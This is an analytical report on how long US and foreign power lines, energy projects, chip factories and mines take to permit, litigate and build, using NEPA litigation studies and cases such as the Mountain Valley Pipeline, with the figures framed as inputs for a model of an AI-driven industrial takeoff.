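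The federal environmental reviews of the power lines took a mean of 4.3 years and a median of 3.7 years from the notice of intent to the last record of decision. These figures are close to those for all environmental impact statements in 2010–2018 (4.5 and 3.5 years), so federal agencies do not seem to be unusually slow with power lines. The shortest review took one year, and the longest took 11, for Boardman to Hemingway, a 290-mile line between Oregon and Idaho.

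Reviews took, on average, nearly five months longer for each additional 100 miles of line. But the correlation is 0.41, so length accounts for only about 17% of the variation in review times. A 60-mile line in Washington state took 7.8 years to review, while a 224-mile line from Minnesota to the Canadian border took 2.4. A modeler could use the trend to estimate an average, but it would be a poor forecast for any single line.

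The same list gives the year each developer proposed its line and, for finished lines, the year of completion. The 18 finished lines took a median of seven years. Another 13 were still unfinished when the study came out in March 2024, nine to 19 years after they were proposed. Counting these as still waiting, as in the survival analysis of the interconnection queue, raises the median to about 12 years. This excludes two lines whose status is unknown. The estimate is rough because the list omits cancelled lines and overrepresents those with slow reviews, which were more likely to be under review at some point in the decade.

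A takeoff model could use 12 years for a long new line that crosses federal land, and perhaps seven for one that meets no serious opposition. These figures don't apply to the short lines that make up most of the list. Manitius and colleagues did not measure how long those took. A data centre next to an existing high-voltage line may need only a few miles of new wire.

### California's delays with and without permits

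A table from California's utility regulator, the CPUC, compares how far behind schedule 357 transmission projects by the state's three large utilities opened or are expected to open. Among projects that the California grid operator had approved, the average delay was about the same for those that needed a CPUC permit and those that didn't.

| Projects approved by the grid operator | Number | Grid operator's approval to permit application (years) | Application to permit (years) | Delay in opening (years) |
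|---|---|---|---|---|
| No permit needed | 41 | – | – | 5.4 |
| Simpler permit ("permit to construct") | 4 | 5.75 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Full permit ("certificate of public convenience and necessity") | 6 | 4 | 3.9 | 5.2 |

The 41 projects without a permit did not open much closer to their planned dates than those with one, so permits are not the main reason for late projects. Something that both groups share must cause much of the delay. Likely causes are the utility's own planning and engineering, the purchase of land and equipment, and the need to find a time when existing lines can be switched off for the work. The table does not record the reasons.

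It also shows that utilities waited four to six years after the grid operator's approval before applying for a permit. For both types of permit, that was longer than the regulator took to decide. The utilities presumably spent some of this time planning routes and doing environmental surveys for the application, work that AI could speed up. The rest may reflect their priorities and budgets, which a faster regulator would not change.

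The comparison measures how late projects opened relative to their plans, so it misses any time for permits that was already in the plans. Suppose a utility plans three years for a project without a permit and eight years for one with a permit, and both open five years late. The delays are equal, but the first project took eight years and the second took 13. The table therefore can't show that permits add no time, only that removing them would probably not have made these projects open on time. With only ten permitted projects, one or two unusual cases could also change the averages.

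Projects outside the grid operator's planning process had much shorter delays. The 233 that needed no permit opened an average of 0.8 years late. Many of these are probably smaller jobs, so the type of work may explain the difference more than the grid operator does.

Boling and Gimre take a similar view of the country as a whole, considering federal permits a secondary or even lesser obstacle for many lines. They put more weight on short-sighted planning that stops at regional borders, disputes over who pays, and financial incentives that favour small projects over large ones. A model of grid expansion should therefore include several years of planning delay before permitting begins. Boling and Gimre think federal permits matter for the long lines that need an EIS, and they recommend that states run their reviews at the same time as the federal one. Arizona approved SunZia in 2022 during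 the federal review, so the state's review added nothing to the wait for the federal decision.

### China and Europe

China builds much longer lines quickly once the government has approved them. The Changji–Guquan line runs about 2,000 miles from Xinjiang in the far west to Anhui in the east and can carry 12 GW, more than three times as much as SunZia. The national government approved it at the end of 2015, construction began in January 2016, and it entered service in 2019. An older line, which runs about 1,200 miles from the Xiangjiaba dam to Shanghai, took less than three years to build, from late 2007 to mid-2010.

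These times leave out the planning before approval, so they are comparable only to SunZia's last stage, which took three years and one month from its second record of decision to opening. That is slightly less time than Changji–Guquan took after its approval, though the Chinese line is almost four times as long. China's advantage is therefore partly that it can build more miles at once. The rest of the gap must come from the years before approval, when a state-owned grid company and a central government have far fewer parties to persuade.

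Germany's experience is closer to the American one. SuedLink, a line of about 430 miles, will carry 4 GW of power, much of it from wind, from the north of the country to the south. Parliament confirmed the need for it in a 2013 law, and the grid companies first planned to open it in 2022. After protests against overhead lines, Germany decided in 2015 to put most of its new long-distance direct-current lines underground, so the companies had to look for a new route. Construction began in 2023 and is expected to finish in 2028, 15 years after parliament confirmed the need for the line.

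## Lawsuits against approved projects

The lawsuit over the route of the SunZia transmission line never stopped construction, so it did not delay the line's opening. Other lawsuits have delayed projects by years. The length of the delay depends on what the court orders and on whether investors wait for the ruling, but most litigation datasets record neither. They record how long cases last, which can be much longer than the delay to the project.

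### Three ways to lose time

Plaintiffs often ask for a preliminary injunction, a court order that can stop work before the court has fully examined the approval. According to the Congressional Research Service, they must show that they are likely to win, that they would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favour a halt. *Breaking the NEPA Litigation Doom Loop* (2026) describes Cardinal-Hickory Creek, a power line that would connect 161 renewable energy projects. Courts stopped it twice in five years even though it had a full environmental impact statement. The paper is from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants Congress to limit such orders.

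If a judge cancels the approval (vacatur), the project is delayed by a new review and possibly by a second lawsuit over the new decision. Many courts first weigh the seriousness of the agency's error against the disruption that cancelling would cause. A finished project therefore has a better chance of keeping its permit than one where construction has not started.

Dominion Energy's power line across the James River in Virginia shows how much the timing of a ruling matters. The company switched the line on in February 2019. Three days later, an appeals court cancelled the permit, ruling that the Army Corps of Engineers had not studied the environmental effects thoroughly enough. After the court amended its order, a district judge let the line keep running while the Corps wrote an environmental impact statement. The Institute for Progress reports that this review was still unfinished in February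 2026. The line kept running through those seven years of extra review, but the same ruling two years earlier could have stopped construction.

Third, lenders wait for the ruling because a cancelled permit could leave them with a half-built plant. This delay does not appear in any court record.

An injunction may cover only a small part of the time a case spends in court. In 2012 the US Forest Service approved the thinning of about 7,000 acres of forest in California, and an environmental group sued in September 2013. In February 2017 a judge ordered the work to stop until the agency supplied more information. The judge lifted the order in March 2018, and the group lost its appeal in June 2019. The injunction was in force for 13 months of a case that lasted five years and nine months. Work had still not begun in earnest when a wildfire burned the site in 2020, according to *The Procedural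 Hangover*, a 2025 study by the Breakthrough Institute, another think tank that favours permitting reform.

### How often large projects face a lawsuit

For *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* (2023), Bennon and Wilson searched legal databases for suits over each of 355 energy and transport projects that had a final EIS between 2010 and mid-2018. They found suits against 100 of the projects, or 28%. For 89 of those 100, at least one suit claimed a violation of NEPA.

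The rate varies widely by type of project. The table shows the larger groups that matter for energy, with three transport groups for comparison.

| Type of project | Number | Mean length of review (years) | Share with a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipelines | 18 | 2.1 | 56% |
| Solar | 22 | 2.4 | 64% |
| Wind | 13 | 3.6 | 38% |
| Transmission lines | 42 | 3.8 | 31% |
| Hydropower | 14 | 4.7 | 0% |
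| Light rail | 16 | 5.1 | 50% |
| Highway improvements | 71 | 7.1 | 20% |
| New highways | 31 | 9.6 | 26% |

The groups are so small that one more lawsuit against a wind farm would raise the litigation rate for wind farms by almost eight percentage points. The article also gives two different rates for pipelines, 50% in the text and 56% in its table.

Other researchers have called NEPA lawsuits rare, and their figures are compatible with these. In a 2020 study that Bennon and Wilson review, Ruple and Race estimated that plaintiffs challenge about one in 450 NEPA decisions. Most of those decisions are categorical exclusions for minor actions that people have little reason to challenge, so the low rate doesn't show how likely a lawsuit is for a new power plant that needs a full EIS.

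The 64% for solar probably overstates the current risk. *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court* (2025), by the research institute Resources for the Future, reports suits against 12 of 32 solar projects with an EIS, or 38%. It draws partly on Bennon and Wilson's data. The 64% is based on a similar number of sued projects, 14, but the institute covered a longer period and found more projects that nobody sued. It identified no suits filed after 2014 against the Bureau of Land Management's approvals of solar and wind projects.

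Bennon and Wilson also found that projects facing lawsuits were more likely to be cancelled, even after controlling for project type. The lawsuits did not necessarily cause the cancellations. Of the four solar projects in the Resources for the Future study that were sued and later cancelled, two ended for unrelated reasons. One was no longer economic, and the other could not get a state wildlife permit.

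### How long the cases last

The Breakthrough Institute's first study, *Understanding NEPA Litigation* (2024), covered 387 NEPA cases that reached federal appeals courts between 2013 and 2022. On average, 4.2 years passed between the publication of the environmental review and the end of the appeal, or 3.9 years for energy projects. Agencies won about 80% of the appeals overall and 71% of those over energy projects.

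Eric Biber, an environmental law scholar, objected on the blog Legal Planet that a sample of appeals leaves out the many cases that end in district court because the parties settle or the loser does not appeal. The sample therefore undercounts lawsuits and makes the typical one look longer than it is. It may also contain the wrong mix of projects, for example if energy cases settle more often than forest cases.

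Even the number of appeals depends on the counting rules. The yearly tally in *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, by the practitioners Danko, Hernandez and Wagner, includes only 234 appeals court decisions for the same ten years. They counted decisions on the substance of NEPA, which may explain part of the difference.

The Breakthrough Institute responded in 2025 with a study of more than 1,400 cases from district and appeals courts. The median project spent one year and seven months in court, and 7% spent more than six years. In 26% of rulings, the court found a legal flaw and ordered the agency to revise its analysis.

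The table compares what each duration measures. It includes a study of the Forest Service by Keele and Malmsheimer (2018), which Bennon and Wilson summarise.

| Sample | Clock | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 387 appeals, 2013–2022 | Environmental review to end of appeal | Mean 4.2 years |
| Over 1,400 district and appeals cases | Time in court | Median 1 year 7 months |
| Same study, all projects | Final approval to final ruling | Median 2.5 years |
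| Same study, energy projects | Final approval to final ruling | Median 3 years |
| Forest Service cases, 1989–2008 | Time in court | Median 534 days |

The 2.5-year figure comes from the Breakthrough Institute's *Navigating NEPA*, the interactive version of the 2025 study. It includes the wait before the first suit, which plaintiffs typically filed less than six months after the approval. That wait and the median time in court add up to about two years at most, but the overall median can still be 2.5 years because the medians of separate stages need not add up to the median of the whole.

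The new study answers only part of Biber's objection. In *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA's Impact* (Legal Planet, 2025), he welcomed the district court cases but noted that the sample still contains only cases with a decision in Westlaw, a commercial legal database. It omits suits that settle or end without such a decision, which are probably shorter. In the Forest Service study, the median was about a year for settled cases and 534 days, or about a year and a half, for all cases. If other agencies' cases are similar, the missing settlements inflate the 2025 median by months. Most of the gap between 1.6 and 4.2 years comes from adding the district court cases and from changing the period measured and the statistic used.

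The study also can't show how many approved projects avoid a lawsuit, because it includes only projects that were sued. Biber suggested following every proposed project in a category through approval and any lawsuits. The lists from Bennon and Wilson and from Resources for the Future come closest to this, but they include only projects that completed a review.

Biber warns that the share of rulings each side wins is weak evidence about the merits of the suits, because plaintiffs and agencies choose which cases to settle and which to fight. This undercuts the Breakthrough Institute's reading of the agencies' many victories as a sign that most suits only obstruct. A forecast of delays can still use the plaintiffs' win rate as a rough upper limit on how often courts cancel approvals, because some agencies that lose keep their approvals while they correct the review.

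### Why projects with lawsuits opened about as soon as others

Resources for the Future found that wind and solar projects took an average of 41.2 months from the record of decision to operation if they faced a lawsuit, and 40.9 months if they didn't. This seems at first to contradict the Breakthrough Institute's median of three years between an energy project's approval and the final court ruling.

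A lawsuit can last years without delaying a project because the developer can build while the case runs. Suppose a solar plant needs 41 months after approval to arrange finance, build and connect to the grid. Opponents sue in month 4, lose in the district court in month 16 and lose their appeal in month 40. The Breakthrough Institute would record a duration of more than three years, but the plant would still open in month 41 as planned. In real cases, district courts usually took about a year and appeals at least two more, and four of the 12 solar projects with an environmental impact statement and a lawsuit opened before the appeals courts had ruled.

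The two averages also combine opposite results for wind and solar. Wind projects with lawsuits took about 16 months longer than those without, while solar projects with lawsuits took about 15 months less. Lawsuits presumably don't speed up construction, so the two groups of solar projects must have differed in other ways. Ten of the solar projects with lawsuits were on a federal fast track and had to start construction by 30 September 2011 to qualify for federal loan guarantees, which gave their developers a strong reason to build during the lawsuits. These projects might have opened even sooner without the lawsuits.

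Cancelled projects have no opening date, so the averages exclude them. Of the 24 solar, wind and geothermal projects that faced a suit, the institute found that court challenges caused or contributed to the cancellation of three and seriously delayed six others. The Casa Diablo IV geothermal project in California was delayed by about seven years after a state appeals court ruled that a local agency had to redo its review and permit.

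Some developers gave up part of their project to save time. The developer of Panoche Valley, a solar plant in California, agreed to make it smaller before environmental groups could appeal. Such a settlement looks like a short lawsuit in the data, although it permanently reduces a plant's output.

The institute considered its sample too small for a meaningful statistical test, and it has amended its findings on project timelines since publication. The similarity between 41.2 and 40.9 months is therefore weak evidence that lawsuits cause no delay. The counts of ended and delayed projects are more useful, because they suggest that most suits cause little delay and a minority cause a long one. Adding the median time in court to every project would overstate the delay for the first group and understate it for the second.

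### The Mountain Valley Pipeline

The Mountain Valley Pipeline, one of the costly minority, carries natural gas 303 miles from West Virginia to southern Virginia. According to *MVP Basics*, a timeline by the pipeline's opponents, its developer proposed it in 2014, applied to FERC on 23 October 2015 and hoped to finish in late 2018. The Permitting Dashboard shows that FERC published the final EIS on 23 June 2017 and approved the pipeline on 13 October. Construction began in early 2018, and the pipeline entered service in June 2024, more than five years late.

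Environmental groups challenged FERC's approval in December 2017, and the federal appeals court in Washington upheld it on 19 February 2019. A dataset that covered only this case would record a win for the agency after 14 months.

But the pipeline also needed permission to cross a national forest, hundreds of streams and the habitat of protected species. Each permission came from a different agency, and opponents could challenge each one separately. Most of these cases went to the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. The early rulings in the table come from Marie (2019), *Mountain Valley Pipeline*, and the later ones from the Congressional Research Service's *Mountain Valley Pipeline* (2024).

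| Approval | First issued | What the courts did | Last reissued |
|---|---|---|---|
| FERC certificate | October 2017 | Upheld it in February 2019 | – |
| Forest Service and Bureau of Land Management approvals | December 2017 | Cancelled them in July 2018 and again in 2022 | May 2023 |
| Fish and Wildlife Service opinion on protected species | November 2017 | Suspended it in October 2019 and cancelled its 2020 replacement in 2022 | March 2023 |
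| Army Corps permit for water crossings | Late 2017 | Rejected the use of a general permit in 2018 and 2020 | June 2023 |
| West Virginia water certification | 2021 | Cancelled it in April 2023 | June 2023 |

On 27 July 2018, after construction had begun, the Fourth Circuit for the first time cancelled federal approvals for the Mountain Valley Pipeline to cross a short stretch of federal forest. It ruled that the Forest Service had accepted a faulty analysis of how much soil would wash into streams, and that the Bureau of Land Management had not properly considered using existing corridors. FERC then temporarily stopped work on the whole pipeline, according to JD Supra's *The Mountain Valley Pipeline*.

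The agencies issued new approvals, and the court cancelled the forest approvals a second time in 2022. The final versions came four years and ten months after the first cancellation. Each new approval also had to be consistent with the others, because federal agencies could not rely on a species opinion that a court had cancelled. Repeated rounds of approval and cancellation can keep a project in court for years even if no single case lasts very long.

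A wider permitting bill that would have approved the pipeline failed in the Senate in December 2022 by 47 votes to 47, according to *Senator Manchin Public Efforts for Completion of Mountain Valley Pipeline*, from the senator's office. Congress then approved the pipeline in the Fiscal Responsibility Act, which the president signed on 3 June 2023. The act ratified every federal approval the pipeline needed and barred courts from reviewing them. It allowed challenges to the pipeline provision itself only in the appeals court in Washington.

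The Fourth Circuit nevertheless halted work in the national forest that July while it considered whether the act was constitutional. The Supreme Court lifted the halt on 27 July 2023. The developer reported the pipeline complete on 10 June 2024, and FERC allowed service to start the next day, less than 11 months after the Supreme Court's order.

The agencies had already reissued the forest approvals and the species opinion before the act passed, so its main benefit was probably protecting them from being cancelled again. Such protection is hard to extend to many projects, because Congress had to name this one in a bill that both parties needed to pass. Opponents have since challenged the pipeline's Southgate extension into North Carolina. In 2026 its developer was preparing to resume work in Virginia after new orders from the Fourth Circuit, according to E&E News' *Pipeline developer to restart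 Virginia project this week*.

### Do faster reviews attract more lawsuits?

Agencies that save time by writing thinner reviews may lose some of it in court. Ruple and Race found that agencies with longer reviews tended to face fewer lawsuits, and they warned that faster reviews could delay projects. Bennon and Wilson's figures show a similar pattern. Solar projects and pipelines had reviews lasting little more than two years and lawsuit rates above 50%, while new highways had reviews lasting almost ten years and a lawsuit rate of 26%.

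Bennon and Wilson suggest that money explains much of this difference. A private developer pays for every month of waiting, so it may prefer to finish the review sooner and risk a lawsuit. A highway department spends public money and can keep adding studies until little is left to challenge in court, which lawyers call litigation-proofing. In a 2010 survey, Forest Service officials often ranked the likelihood of a lawsuit above the likely environmental effects as a reason to write a full environmental impact statement.

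These comparisons are between agencies and types of project, which differ in much more than the length of their reviews. In Bennon and Wilson's statistical models of individual projects, the only predictors of a lawsuit they report as significant are being a solar project and having a supplemental environmental impact statement. The second result points the other way, toward more lawsuits after longer reviews, since supplements take extra time. This is probably because agencies write supplements when they already expect a lawsuit.

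In 2010 and 2011, the Bureau of Land Management rushed reviews of solar and wind projects under a fast-track programme so that they could qualify for stimulus money. Plaintiffs challenged ten of the solar projects and three of the wind projects, and some complained that the rush had led to poor reviews and too little consultation with tribes. Resources for the Future concluded that faster reviews can lead to more lawsuits, particularly for the first projects to use them.

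But these were also among the first very large solar plants on public desert land, and they might have attracted suits after slower reviews too. The agencies and developers won most of the cases. The later lack of suits could mean that the bureau consulted people more carefully, that developers chose less sensitive sites, or that opponents had learned they would probably lose.

If faster reviews do lead to more lawsuits, and the effect is as large as the gap between transmission lines and solar plants, then an agency that cuts its reviews from four years to two would see the share of projects with a lawsuit rise from 30% to 60%. Every project would save two years, but an extra three in ten would face a suit, so the average delay per suit would have to exceed 6.7 years (2 ÷ 0.3) for the faster reviews to lose more time than they saved. Only 7% of projects in the Breakthrough Institute's study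 were in court for more than six years. Faster reviews would therefore still save time on average, though more projects would face a long delay. The calculation leaves out projects that a lawsuit stops entirely.

Agencies could use AI to check a review for gaps before publishing it, and opponents could use it to find the remaining gaps and draft a complaint cheaply. The existing data can't show whether AI would help agencies or opponents more.

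### What Seven County changed

On 29 May 2025 the Supreme Court made environmental reviews harder to overturn in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about a proposed railway in Utah. The Court ruled unanimously that judges must accept an agency's choices about the scope and detail of a review if they fall within a "broad zone of reasonableness". Agencies also don't have to study the effects of separate projects, even foreseeable ones. Later that year, for example, an appeals court let FERC approve a gas pipeline without treating the power plant it would supply as part of the same project.

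The Court added that a flaw in a review does not necessarily justify cancelling the approval, unless there is reason to think the agency might reject the project after a fuller study. The Institute for Progress points out that this passage was not necessary to decide the case, so it does not strictly bind lower courts.

Lower courts have followed the decision closely. *One Year After Seven County* (2026), a review by the law firm WilmerHale, found that agencies won more than 80% of 44 rulings that applied the decision. Danko and colleagues list 12 appeals court rulings that addressed NEPA in 2025 after the decision, and agencies won 11 of them outright. Agencies had won 11 of 19 earlier in the year.

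Agencies also won 80% of appeals between 2013 and 2022, so this change may look large only because the early months of 2025 were unusually bad for them. If plaintiffs now bring only their strongest cases, the agencies' win rate could also stay the same even though the law has become much harder on plaintiffs.

The decision's effect on remedies may matter more for how long projects are delayed. By March 2026, lower courts had cancelled only three agency actions since the decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Environmentalists Push Reluctant Courts to Probe Permit Reviews* (2026). WilmerHale also found that courts increasingly leave an approval in force while the agency corrects its review. If lenders come to trust this, they have less reason to wait for a ruling.

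There is little sign so far that opponents have stopped suing. Appeals courts issued 32 NEPA decisions in 2025, above the average of 23 for 2006–2024, but many of these cases began before the Supreme Court ruled. Lawyers told Bloomberg Government that new suits had not slowed. The published counts since the ruling record who won, so they don't show whether cases have become shorter.

WilmerHale expects plaintiffs to rely more on other laws, such as the Endangered Species Act and public land laws. Some courts have begun to extend the same deference to species cases, but agencies still have to meet each law's separate requirements. The Mountain Valley Pipeline lost its biological opinion under the Endangered Species Act and its forest approvals partly under public land laws. A similar pipeline could still lose these approvals even if courts upheld its environmental impact statement.

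## Chip factories and mines

An AI-driven industrial boom would need chips and metals as well as electricity. Worldwide, a new chip factory has taken an average of just under two years from the start of construction to production. A new mine takes an average of about 16 years, but that is measured from the discovery of the deposit. Construction takes only a little over two of those years, so most of the difference comes from the years before it begins.

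### How long chip factories take to build

The most detailed comparison is in *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. VerWey measured the time from the start of construction to the start of production for 635 chip factories built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. The mean was 682 days. Japan was fastest, at 584 days, followed by South Korea (620), Taiwan (654), Europe and the Middle East (690), China (701), the Americas (736) and Southeast Asia (781).

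The market research firm TrendForce and others quote 736 days as the US figure, but that number covers the Americas over three decades. The average for the United States alone rose 38% from the first decade to the last, as the table shows. Dashes mark averages that VerWey plots without giving a figure.

| | Mean days, 1990–2000 | Mean days, 2000–2010 | Mean days, 2010–2020 | Factories, 1990–2000 | Factories, 2010–2020 |
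|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 665 | – | 918 | 55 | 22 |
| China | – | 747 | 675 | 14 | 95 |
| Taiwan | 610 | 703 | 642 | 27 | 27 |

Chip factories became more complex over this period, but that can't fully explain the American slowdown, because building times in China and Taiwan fell in the last decade. The owners' nationality doesn't explain it either, since foreign companies such as Samsung and TSMC own most of the large advanced factories in China, and those opened quickly. One possibility is that American contractors lost practice as the number of projects fell from 55 to 22, though the data don't show whether this is the cause.

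The sample leaves out expansions of existing sites, which leading companies often prefer. It also leaves out factories that had not started production by December 2020, so the averages for the last decade are probably somewhat too low.

VerWey attributes part of the American slowness to permits. But the 918 days start with construction, so they exclude any wait for permits needed before ground-breaking. Permits can explain the increase only if they delayed work already under way.

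A newer estimate does include permits and design. Exyte, an engineering company that builds chip factories, estimates a total of about 38 months in the United States and 19 in Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. Exyte blames the longer US time on slow permits and on American crews not working around the clock. Robots could remove the second cause without changing the law. Exyte's figures are a builder's typical times, not averages from a list of projects, so they are harder to check than VerWey's.

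### The permits a factory needs before construction

A chip factory uses large amounts of water and hazardous chemicals, so it needs approvals from all levels of government. The table lists the main approvals.

| Approval | Usual authority | When the company needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning and building permits | Town or county | Before construction |
| Preconstruction air permit | State or local agency, subject to federal review | Before construction |
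| Stormwater plan and permit | State or Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Before clearing the site |
| Permit to fill wetlands or streams | Army Corps of Engineers | Before work in those areas |
| Checks on protected species and historic sites | Federal agencies | Before a federal permit or subsidy that requires them |
| Air operating permit | State or local agency | Often after the factory starts up |

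The air permit usually affects the schedule most. A 2017 report by the president's science advisers called the Clean Air Act's preconstruction and operating permits the main obstacle to timely approval and found that permitting could take 12 to 18 months for some large projects. VerWey and *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*, from the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), both repeat that range, so they aren't independent evidence for it. The EPA later set a goal of deciding on permits within six months.

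In September 2025 the EPA issued guidance that lets companies start building the non-emitting parts of a plant before they have the air permit. If local agencies follow it, a company could put up much of the building while it waits for the permit, so part of that wait would no longer delay the project.

Permit reviews can overlap. When Samsung wanted to expand its factory in Austin, Texas, in 2014, the Army Corps of Engineers, the state environmental agency and the city reviewed the project at the same time. Other approvals come as a surprise late in the process. GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, had to wait for two town boards in New York to change their zoning rules.

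A factory can also need new air permits after it opens, because chipmakers constantly replace and adjust their equipment. Intel avoided this at a factory in Aloha, Oregon, with a flexible permit that capped total emissions. Under the cap it made 150 to 200 changes that would otherwise have needed separate permits, and by its own account saved hundreds of working days. These permits matter for a takeoff model if AI speeds up chip design and factories have to change their processes more often.

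### TSMC in Arizona and Micron in New York

The wait before construction differed greatly between TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, and Micron, an American memory chip maker.

| | TSMC's first Arizona factory | Micron's first New York factory |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | May 2020 | October 2022 |
| Start of construction | April 2021 | January 2026 |
| Production | Last quarter of 2024 | Expected in 2030 |
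| Wait before construction | 11 months | 3 years 3 months |
| Construction to production | About 3.5 years | At least 4 years, as planned |

TSMC started building in the desert north of Phoenix before Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises chip factories, so no federal subsidy review could delay the ground-breaking. Construction and equipment installation took roughly 1,300 days, which was most of the four and a half years and about 40% longer than VerWey's average for US factories in the 2010s.

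In July 2023 TSMC moved the planned start of production at its first Arizona factory from 2024 to 2025 because it could not find enough skilled workers to install the equipment. TrendForce recorded this as a one-year delay, but the factory reached volume production in the last quarter of 2024, within the year TSMC had first announced.

Micron planned to start building its factory in Clay, near Syracuse, in 2024. The site includes about 200 acres of wetlands, so the company needed a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers. It also wanted a federal subsidy, and New York State requires its own environmental review. The notice of intent for the federal environmental impact statement (EIS) appeared in March 2024, 17 months after Micron announced the factory. The final EIS came out in November 2025, 20 months after the notice, and Micron broke ground two months later.

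The reviews probably account for only part of the wait. Memory-chip prices slumped in 2023, and Micron cut its investment. In June 2025 it decided to build a second factory in Idaho, which it expected to open before the first one in New York. A company that needed the New York factory urgently might have applied sooner, though it would still have faced the 20 months of review.

Companies delayed other factories for financial reasons too. Intel pushed the opening of its Ohio plant from 2025 to the end of 2026, and later to 2030 or 2031. It made the last postponement to save cash and match construction to demand, not because of permits. A takeoff model that assumes very strong demand for chips should leave out such delays.

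### The 2024 exemption from federal review

Chip factories on private land could often avoid a NEPA review until the CHIPS Act offered them federal subsidies. Before the act passed, CSIS's *What Environmental Regulations Mean for Fab Construction* warned that federal money could subject factories to reviews they would not otherwise have needed. VerWey had raised the same problem in 2021 and cited the mean of 4.5 years for an EIS. Micron's final EIS took less than half that time.

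Congress responded with the Building Chips in America Act, which the president signed on 2 October 2024. Under the act, a CHIPS subsidy does not trigger a NEPA review if the project meets any one of three conditions:

- Construction began by the end of 2024.
- The federal support consists only of loans or loan guarantees.
- Grants cover no more than 10% of the project's cost.

The exemption came more than two years after the subsidies, when several of the largest recipients were already building. It covers only the review that the subsidy would trigger. A factory that fills wetlands still needs the Army Corps permit, a separate federal decision with its own NEPA review, and the act doesn't change air permits or state reviews. The exemption therefore does little for a difficult site such as Micron's. For a factory on dry industrial land, the air permit is likely to take the longest of the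 remaining approvals.

### Sixteen years from discovery to production

The most widely quoted figures for mines come from the mining database of S&P Global, a data company. In its 2023 study of 127 mines that opened between 2002 and 2023, the time from discovery to commercial production averaged 15.7 years and ranged from six to 32 years. *Mine development times* (Bonakdarpour, Hoffman and Rajan, 2024) breaks the mean down by stage.

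| Stage | All 127 mines (years) | 34 copper mines (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery, exploration and studies | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| Decision to build | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Construction to start-up | 2.3 | 2.4 |

The time in the first row includes permitting, but the study does not separate it from drilling, engineering and raising money. Much of that work takes years even without a regulator. According to a 2021 White House report that VerWey quotes, developing a strategic minerals project takes at least ten years, not counting permits.

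The latest update, *From Discovery to Delay* (Manalo, 2026), gives an average of 14 years for 203 operating mines. Another 29 projects had reached feasibility studies but were not yet operating, and Manalo estimates that they will take nearly 30 years. The average for all 232 is 16 years.

Manalo also describes the 30 years as five times the lead time of the 1990s, but that contrast largely results from how the sample was chosen. The sample contains only deposits discovered since 1990, so a mine that opened by the end of 1999 can't have taken more than ten years. It leaves out the slow mines of that decade, which were discovered in the 1970s or 1980s. A separate S&P Global study provides a better comparison. It found that lead times rose from 12.7 years for mines that opened in 2005–2009 to almost 18 years for those that opened in 2020–2023. That rise is too large to dismiss, though it doesn't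 show how much of the extra time went on permits.

### Three mines behind the US average

Mining companies often say that it takes 29 years to open a mine in the United States. The industry campaign Minerals Make Life still used the figure in 2026, in *U.S. Still Heavily Import-Reliant for Minerals*, to argue for faster permits. Three editions of S&P Global's research give very different US averages.

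| Edition | What the sample includes | US average (years) | Comparison (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mines that had opened | 13 | Canada 16, Australia 15 |
| 2024 | Opened mines and many pending projects | 29 | Canada 27, Australia 20 |
| 2025 | Opened mines and 20 pending projects | 19.1 | World 15.5 |

The 13-year figure is based on three mines, Pogo, Ruby Hill and Eagle, which opened in 2006, 2007 and 2014. None is on federal land, and Michigan granted Eagle its permit only a year after the feasibility study. Bonakdarpour and colleagues reasonably objected that these mines were exceptions, and added ten American projects that had not yet opened. The National Mining Association, the industry's lobby group, supported their study but did not supply the data.

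The 2024 study assumed that projects with no planned opening date would open in 2030. The average is 29 years for all 13 U.S. mines and 13 years for the three that aren't pending, which implies about 34 years for the ten pending projects. The same calculation gives 33 or 34 years for Canada's pending projects. The U.S. average is therefore longer than Canada's mainly because pending projects make up a larger share of the U.S. sample, 10 of 13 compared with about 19 of 30.

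Counting unfinished projects is right in principle, as in the survival analysis of the interconnection queue. But a snapshot of unfinished projects contains too many slow ones, because fast projects are finished sooner. Some unfinished projects may also never open. The 2025 edition, *From 6 years to 18 years* (Manalo 2025), used a different sample, and its US average was ten years lower. Changes in American permitting between June 2024 and April 2025 could not have caused that drop.

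### Years without an application

After finding a deposit on most federal land, a mining company can hold its claim indefinitely without digging if it pays an annual fee or does a minimum of work, as the Department of the Interior explains in its report on mining law. Companies value this because it gives them time to raise money and wait for better prices or technology. S&P Global's averages include all of those years, even if no agency has received an application.

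Other causes of delay have little to do with permits in the American sense. Manalo's 2025 list includes Tampakan, a copper and gold project in the Philippines, where a province banned open-pit mining for 12 years, and Wafi-Golpu in Papua New Guinea, where the government and the companies have been negotiating over how to share the profits.

The early years of a mining project can also require permits, because a company has to drill hundreds or thousands of holes to map a deposit. On land run by the Bureau of Land Management, it can disturb up to five acres after a notice that the bureau reviews within 15 days, but needs an approved exploration plan to disturb more, according to SME's *Permitting Timelines*, a paper from the professional society of mining engineers. IISD's *Permitting for Critical Minerals* (2026), a guide for governments from a Canadian think tank, keeps exploration permits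 separate and defines mine permitting as the approvals a company needs to begin construction, which is the more useful definition for a takeoff model.

### From application to approval

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, measured this narrower period in *Hardrock Mining* for all 68 mine plans that the Bureau of Land Management and the Forest Service approved in fiscal years 2010 to 2014. The mean time from submission to approval was about two years, with a range of less than a month to more than 11 years. The fastest approval was in an area of Washington state that already had mines, and the Forest Service decided it needed no further NEPA analysis. The slowest was in Idaho, where the company and the bureau disagreed about what the plan had to contain.

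The average is too low for a large copper or lithium mine. Of the 68 plans, 46 were for gold, clay or stone, and only two were for copper. The smallest mine covered five acres. The period also ends when the agency approves the plan, but the company must then post a bond for cleaning up the site and may need other federal, state and local permits. Thirteen of the 68 mines were not operating by November 2015. Four of these had not completed the bond. The other nine had finished the whole federal process, but some lacked investors or other permits.

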